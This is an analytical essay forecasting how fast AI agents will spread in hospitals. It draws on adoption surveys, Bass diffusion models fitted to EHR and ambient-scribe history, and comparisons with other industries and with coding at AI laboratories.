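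Epic can therefore spread a new kind of AI quickly. HIT Consultant reports that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, and Healthcare Dive puts Epic's share of the 2024 market for hospital EHRs at 42%. But these customers have to wait for Epic to release new tools. Its Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build agents without writing code, will be widely available only in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. An early user, ECU Health in North Carolina, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients and saves an estimated 20 hours a week, or half of one full-time job. HLTH (2026) reports that such agents need continued monitoring, because changes in the data can make them less accurate.

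*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits to reduce delays in getting an appointment. This would go well beyond summarising a transfer request, because an agent that conducts part of a visit would do work that insurers pay clinicians for. It would face payment, liability and licensing obstacles even if the hospital and its main supplier both wanted it.

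### What the 3% counts

The most quoted figure on agents in hospitals is that only 3% of health systems use them. McHugh and Higley, who are consultants, repeated it in August 2026 and credited a Microsoft study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, and The Health Management Academy, a company that researches health systems, surveyed health-system executives for the study. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* reports that 3% of respondents had agents in live workflows, 43% were piloting or testing them, and a third had no plans to explore them within one to two years. The Health Management Academy's *The Readiness Gap* puts the share with agents in live workflows at about 4% and names the journal as *NEJM AI*, a sister publication.

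The survey came out in December 2025, before the ChatGPT link, Connectors and Agent Factory's first users. McHugh and Higley also write that about 75% of the leaders were focused on pilots and exploration. That figure, the 3% with live agents and the third with no plans add up to about 111%, so they can't all be answers to one question.

Other evidence from the time points to very low use. *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025* (Pennic, 2025) reports that only one of the organisations KLAS interviewed was using agentic AI. Yet 61% of the executives Deloitte surveyed were already building agentic AI or had secured a budget for it. This is compatible with low use, because a hospital with a budget and a pilot counts in Deloitte's figure but not in Microsoft's.

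A 4% figure that circulates in 2026 covers AI of any kind, not agents specifically. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Closing the Gap Between AI Pilots and Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of more than 60 technology leaders in which 4%, or two or three people, had scaled AI with measurable outcomes. Another survey, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, found that 75% relied on human validation and 12.5% got the most value from fully autonomous AI. Every percentage it reports is a multiple of 12.5%, so it may have had as few as eight respondents.

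In Deloitte's survey, 98% of the same executives expected to cut costs by at least 10% within two to three years. In the most favourable group of hospitals that Dranove and colleagues studied, costs fell by 3.4% from the third year after adopting a basic EHR. Unless agents cut costs by about three times as much in less time, most of these executives are too optimistic, as RAND was about EHRs.

The American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* summarises a 2025 survey of 101 executives whose reasons for holding back support both sides. Only 12% thought AI algorithms were robust enough to rely on, which supports Patel's view that the models are to blame. But only 13% had a clear strategy for fitting AI into clinical work, a problem that better models would not solve.

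### Around the hospital

Clinicians can also use AI without waiting for their hospital to adopt it. In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which helps with documentation and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Some clinicians use tools that their employer has not approved, as Canadian doctors did with AI scribes.

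Unapproved use of AI skips procurement, committees and integration, so it can spread as fast as a consumer app. Hospital surveys mostly miss it because the people who fill them in don't know about it, which makes AI adoption look slower than it is. But unapproved tools can do less because they aren't connected to the EHR. They can advise a clinician but can't place orders, and she has to describe the patient or paste in parts of the chart. Pasting identifiable data into a tool whose maker has no agreement with the hospital can break federal privacy law.

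This behaviour is also evidence about the main dispute, because clinicians who take legal risks to use a tool must already find it useful, and approval is probably what holds back its official use. If they ignore a tool they could freely use, it is probably not good enough, as Patel would expect. The same test applies to patients, some of whom ignored hospitals' own AI tools.

Patients can ask a chatbot about a rash or a bill without anyone's approval or any change at a hospital, and some will decide not to book a visit. This route is normally limited to things that do not require a license, because patients cannot order their own scans or write their own prescriptions.

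### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has begun to move that boundary by allowing one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. New prescriptions would be a larger step, because the AI would have to judge what is wrong with the patient. A state could take that step by letting a company's AI prescribe skin creams for acne, with a physician approving each of the first 200 prescriptions and checking a sample of the later ones.

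This would resemble how colleagues in a hospital watch a new surgeon's first cases closely and later ones less. It would also be much faster, since a company with 20 patients a day would reach its 200th in ten days. Persuading a state to approve each new condition would take longer, and acne creams would be among the easiest cases because a mistake seldom does lasting harm.

Such a company would need no hospital committee, no link to Epic and no retrained staff. Adjerid anticipated such entrants, but they would still need the state's permission and someone to pay, and they couldn't replace a hospital ward. They will probably take over narrow services first, such as renewals and simple skin complaints. Losing even a few patients this way could hurt hospitals, because routine visits bring in money for little effort.

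Utah's automated renewals show that licensing rules can change before hospitals do, but one state that volunteered to go first is a poor guide to how quickly others will follow.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

The best test is to compare organisations that do the same task under different rules, such as hospitals, insurers and billing contractors, which all handle claims. Contractors have fewer committees and no patients to treat, so they face fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. If contractors hand most claims to agents while hospitals are still running pilots, obstacles outside the technology are causing most of the hospitals' delay. If both move slowly, the agents are probably not good enough, as Patel argues. Comparing hospitals with software companies would be less useful, because coding may be easier for AI.

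The timing of any jump in use would also help distinguish the two views. Patel and Byrnes would expect use to rise soon after a much better model appears, even with no change in rules or contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to rise when agents are given access. Epic's plan to admit outside agents in 2027 could test these predictions, especially if it covers ordering tests and updating records. If hospitals' use of agents climbs sharply that year with models they already had, access was the constraint.

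Asking Microsoft's survey question again at the end of 2027 would show whether agents are spreading as fast as earlier AI tools did. Generative AI and ambient scribes reached half of the hospitals measured within about two years. If agents follow the same path from 3% in 2025, about half of health systems will have one in live use by the end of 2027. A figure below 15% would mean that agents are spreading much more slowly than scribes did. To learn why, a forecaster would also need to know how the pilots ended. Pilots that failed because the agent made too many mistakes would support Patel's view, while pilots that met their accuracy targets and then stalled in a committee would support Narayanan and Kapoor's.

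Hospitals could also record how many staff hours each new agent takes to set up. If an agent is like an employee who can copy skills from colleagues, the tenth agent should need far less work than the first, and a hospital that has never used agents should be able to start with one that learned its job elsewhere. If the tenth takes as long as the first, or each hospital has to start over, agents behave like the software hospitals have been installing since El Camino.

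## A worked forecast, and how far it carries beyond hospitals

Forecasters who cannot wait until the end of 2027 to see how fast agents spread can estimate dates from the history of hospital IT. Two products are useful to compare because they face different obstacles. One, the authorisation agent, prepares hospitals' prior-authorisation requests to insurers. The other, the visit agent, conducts routine visits, such as blood-pressure reviews, without a clinician.

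### Choosing the inputs

The EHR and scribe curves mostly count hospitals that have a technology somewhere in the organisation, so the definitions of adoption for agents should be equally loose. A hospital counts as adopting the authorisation agent when the agent assembles and sends requests in at least one department and staff handle only the exceptions. It counts as adopting the visit agent when the agent completes routine visits in at least one clinic.

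The authorisation agent doesn't need better models. MUSC Health already completes 40% of its authorisation requests without human involvement, and the insurer Humana and the Ochsner health system are testing AI that largely automates the process (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*). The visit agent needs models that can handle simple visits safely without human supervision, states that permit it, and insurers that pay for it.

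| Input | Authorisation agent | Visit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Today's models are good enough (sourced, from MUSC) | Models are good enough when the product goes on sale (assumed) |
| First usable product | Start of 2026 (assumed) | Start of 2028, 2030 or 2034 (assumed) |
| Ceiling, the share of hospitals that ever adopt | 90% (assumed) | 58%, from states 80%, insurers 80% and hospitals 90% (assumed) |
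| Discount for other parties | Insurers are ready for 70% of adopters (assumed) | Already in the ceiling |
| Benefit lag | Six months or one year (assumed), or three years (sourced, from advanced EHRs) | One year (assumed), or three or five years (sourced, from advanced EHRs) |

The discount for other parties affects the two agents differently. A hospital can start using the authorisation agent with a single cooperative insurer, but it won't save much staff time until most of its insurers accept the agent's requests, so the discount delays the gain without changing adoption. A hospital can't use the visit agent at all if its state forbids it, so the discount lowers the ceiling on adoption.

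### Three curves

The Bass model needs a *p* (outside influence) and a *q* (imitation) for each setting.

| Setting | *p* | *q* | Status | Years to half, with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsubsidised EHR (Germany) | 0.062 | 0 | Sourced | 11.2 |
| Subsidised EHR (United States) | 0.024 | 0.58 | Sourced | 5.4 |
| Ambient scribe (US hospitals using Epic) | 0.10 | 1.6 | Assumed, to match one sourced figure | 1.7 |

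The German values come from *Bass Models for EHR, RIS and PACS Diffusion in Finland and Germany* by Hüsers, Esdar and colleagues, who describe German hospitals' adoption as driven by almost free market forces. This makes German hospitals a better unsubsidised case than American ones. The pre-HITECH contract rate of 9.6% a year would give about seven years instead of eleven, but it measures contracts signed, not systems in use.

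Germany's curve may be too optimistic. *Diffusion dynamics of electronic health records* (Esdar, Hüsers and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, used a stricter definition of an EHR and found that adoption stalled at about 50% from 2011. Its fit has a *p* of 0.303 and a *q* of −0.544. With a negative *q*, each new adopter makes the next one less likely, and adoption stops when *p* + *qF* reaches zero, at 0.303/0.544 = 56% of hospitals. The later paper's model put adoption at 77% of German hospitals by 2021.

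Nobody seems to have published a Bass fit for scribes. The known figure is the 62.6% of hospitals using Epic that counted as adopters after two years. One figure can't determine two coefficients, so a *p* of 0.49 with no imitation matches it as well as the pair in the table, though both versions put the halfway point between 1.4 and 1.7 years. The curve also describes only Epic's customers. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, the 1,744 adopters were 27% of all US hospitals, so the national share was at least that high. After adjustment for other differences, 70% of non-profit hospitals using Epic had adopted, against 29% of for-profit ones.

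### The dates

Turning the Bass formula around gives the time until a share *F* of eventual adopters has adopted:

*t* = ln[(1 + (*q*/*p*)*F*) / (1 − *F*)] / (*p* + *q*)

On the subsidised EHR curve, the authorisation agent would reach half of all hospitals when 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 of eventual adopters have it. The fraction in the logarithm is then (1 + 24.33 × 0.556)/0.444 = 32.7. Its logarithm is 3.49, and dividing by 0.604 gives 5.8 years, or late 2031.

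For half of all hospitals to gain, more than half must adopt, because insurers are ready for only 70% of adopters. The share needed is 0.5/(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.794 of eventual adopters, which takes 7.6 years to reach. Benefits lag adoption by a year, which brings the date to mid-2034. A gain means a measurable saving of staff time on prior authorisation or, for the visit agent, more patients seen with the same clinical staff.

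| | Early (scribe curve) | Middle (subsidised EHR curve) | Late (unsubsidised EHR curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation agent: half of hospitals adopt | Late 2027 | Late 2031 | Early 2039 |
| Authorisation agent: half of hospitals gain | End of 2028 | Mid-2034 | 2054 |
| Visit agent: half of hospitals adopt | Late 2030 | Mid-2038 | After 2060 |
| Visit agent: half of hospitals gain | Late 2031 | Mid-2041 | After 2060 |

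The early column uses the earliest product date and the shortest lag, and the late column uses the latest date and the longest lag. Every date is calculated, mostly from assumed inputs. Only the two EHR curves and the longer benefit lags are based on measurements.

For the authorisation agent, the evidence favours a date between the early and middle ones. In 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 30% of hospitals said they used generative AI to prepare prior authorisations. Assuming a 90% ceiling, the scribe curve reaches 30% in 1.3 years and the subsidised EHR curve in 4.3. Preparing a request is easier than sending it and dealing with the reply, and Humana and Ochsner were still at the pilot stage in December 2026, so late 2027 looks too early. A reasonable single estimate is that half of hospitals will use the agent by about 2029 or 2030.

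A large vendor could also cause a sudden jump that a smooth curve would miss. Pennic (2026), in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians*, reports that the expansion resolves over 70% of requests without human intervention. That figure covers only one insurer's requests through one vendor's software, which is mostly used in physicians' offices, so it can't replace the assumption that insurers are ready for 70% of adopting hospitals.

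The visit agent probably belongs between the middle and late dates. The early date requires most states and insurers to change their rules within a few years, and so far Utah's automated prescription renewals are a narrow exception. But hospital adoption may be the wrong thing to forecast. If patients take their simple complaints to a company that runs its own AI service, most routine visits could move to AI even if half of hospitals never adopt it.

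### What moves the answer

The table changes one input at a time and shows how far the middle date for gain moves.

| Input changed | Authorisation agent (mid-2034) | Visit agent (mid-2041) |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Scribe: 5 years earlier. Unsubsidised EHR: 18 years later | Scribe: 6 years earlier. Unsubsidised EHR: 24 years later |
| Other parties | Insurers ready for 90%: 1.4 years earlier. For 60%: 1.9 years later | States, insurers and hospitals always agree: 3 years earlier. Only 70% of states permit it: 5 years later |
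| First usable product | A year either way: 1 year | 2028: 2 years earlier. 2034: 4 years later |
| Benefit lag | Six months: half a year earlier. Three years: 2 years later | One year: 2 years earlier. Five years: 2 years later |

The choice of curve matters far more than anything else in the forecast. A forecaster should spend most of the available time working out whether the product is more like a scribe, which takes work off the person who uses it, or an EHR, which gave physicians more to do. Refining the benefit lag from three years to two and a half is hardly worth the effort.

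The readiness of other parties has a smaller effect until it falls below a threshold. If insurers are ready for fewer than 56% of the hospitals that adopt the authorisation agent, fewer than half of all hospitals ever gain from it. The visit agent never reaches half of hospitals if fewer than about 69% of them are in states that permit it. A small change in an assumed number can therefore change the forecast from a date to "never", so a forecast should give the probability that the event never happens as well as a range of years.

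The forecast dates for gains also assume that every adopter with willing partners eventually benefits, but with EHRs, costs fell on average only among the 42% of hospitals in IT-intensive counties. If the same share of adopters gained from agents, half of all hospitals would never gain from either product.

### Mistakes that produce a wrong date

The easiest mistake is to mix measures of adoption. In the fits by Kharrazi and colleagues, the midpoint of adoption falls anywhere from 2006 to 2027, depending on which HIMSS stage counts. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey of businesses asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms expected early in 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched this. Under the new wording,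 the share was between 17% and 20% from December. Joining the two series makes AI use appear to double within about six months, but much of the rise probably comes from the change in wording.

Forecasters also count delays twice. The subsidised EHR curve tracks hospitals that had a working system, so it already includes the months they spent on contracts, committees and installation. Adding England's experience with chest-scan AI as a separate "procurement delay" would count those months again. Multiplying by 58% for the visit agent's ceiling and by 58% again for its gain would be the same mistake. The share of hospitals that gain would then be capped at 33%, so it would never reach half, even on the fastest curve.

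It is also a mistake to generalize from one case, because adoption speed varies between countries. Finland and Germany bought electronic records in the same period. Finnish hospitals had all adopted them by 2007, and the Finnish curve (*p* = 0.041, *q* = 0.580) takes 4.5 years to reach half, compared with 11.2 years for Germany's. Hüsers and colleagues attribute the difference largely to central government, and read Finland's high *q* as a sign of a well-managed roll-out rather than of hospitals copying each other. Differences within one country can be smaller. The coefficients that Liang and colleagues report for American hospitals imply that large hospitals took about four years to reach half and rural hospitals almost six.

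A forecast made just before HITECH proved far too slow after policy changed. *Predicting computerized physician order entry system adoption in US hospitals* (Ford, McAlearney and colleagues, 2008) used three years of survey data and concluded that order entry would take at least 20 years to reach half of the market. In its pessimistic scenario, only 20% of hospitals would adopt by 2038. By 2014, about 68% of hospitals had reached the HIMSS stage that includes order entry. Ford and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting only hospitals that sent at least 75% of their drug orders through the system, but HITECH's subsidies probably explain much of the error. They had warned that new incentives could shorten their timetable.

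### Are hospitals typical?

Four features of hospitals suggest that other industries will adopt AI faster. Licensing rules and payment by insurers, which hold back the visit agent, matter much less in most office work. Mistakes can kill patients, and Bronsoler and colleagues describe health care as naturally cautious about any change. A few vendors dominate the EHR market, and many have argued that this raised prices and slowed adoption.

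Yet Bronsoler and colleagues found much the same pattern in health care as in other industries, with gains that vary greatly between firms and usually take several years to appear.

The comparison is mostly about what happens after adoption, so it supports applying the hospital benefit lag elsewhere. It provides much less evidence about how long organisations take to adopt. Payment rules and licensing mainly affect that earlier stage, and they differ greatly between industries. A forecaster can therefore keep the hospital lag but replace the adoption curve.

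Some differences within medicine may carry over to other industries too. Bronsoler and colleagues describe a study of 87 physicians at 12 clinics that installed EHRs. After an adjustment period, specialists in internal medicine, who mostly look information up, did about 1% more billable work. Paediatricians did 2% less and family doctors 5% less, because they had to enter more information than they retrieved. In a bank or a law firm, knowing who enters information and who uses it might predict gains better than knowing the industry.

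A forecaster looking at an insurance company's own claims desk would drop the discount for other parties, since the insurer doesn't need anyone else to be ready. On the subsidised EHR curve, with the other inputs unchanged, half of insurers would gain by late 2032 instead of mid-2034. On the scribe curve, the date would be four years earlier still.

### AI use by sector

The best official figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the results for the period ending 3 May 2026.

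| Firms | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expected to use it within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Information (such as software and publishing) | 39.7% | about 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | about 39% |
| All firms | 19.8% | 20% to 23% |
| Retail | about 14% | about 17% |

AI use in professional services is close to that in the information sector, with education slightly behind, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports national figures with agriculture, transport and construction near the bottom. Use in the information and finance sectors did not change significantly between December and May, so neither was in the steep part of an S-curve by this measure.

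Health care is catching up in AI use. The Minneapolis Fed reports that the share of health-care firms using AI to produce goods or services more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the share in manufacturing more than doubled. But a dental practice and a hospital chain each count as one firm, so the health-care figure mostly describes small practices. Hospitals are more comparable to large firms, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. In the 2025 hospital survey, 77% reported using generative AI. The hospital question was looser because it had no two-week limit, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the idea that hospitals are slow to adopt every kind of AI.

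That idea was better supported a few years ago. In *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?* (Brookings Institution, 2022), Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that job advertisements asking for AI skills were rarer in health care than in most other industries. They attributed this to regulation, poor access to data, misaligned incentives and the limits of the algorithms. Their data predate ChatGPT, and job advertisements measure how many organisations are building AI themselves. A hospital that buys an AI scribe from its EHR vendor doesn't need to hire anyone with AI skills, so the same method would miss most of the adoption since 2023.

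### Software at the AI laboratories

Programming at AI companies is at the opposite extreme from a hospital ward, because engineers need no licence or insurer's approval to use a coding agent. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

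Google DeepMind's experience shows that such figures are a poor guide to gains. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe different periods or different measures of progress.

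In these laboratories the adoption lag has almost vanished, but people still disagree about the size of the gain. Code is an input to AI research, as notes are to medicine, so a 45-fold rise in code doesn't imply a 45-fold rise in discoveries. A forecaster can assume a shorter adoption lag for software than for hospitals, a matter of months, but still needs separate evidence for the gain.
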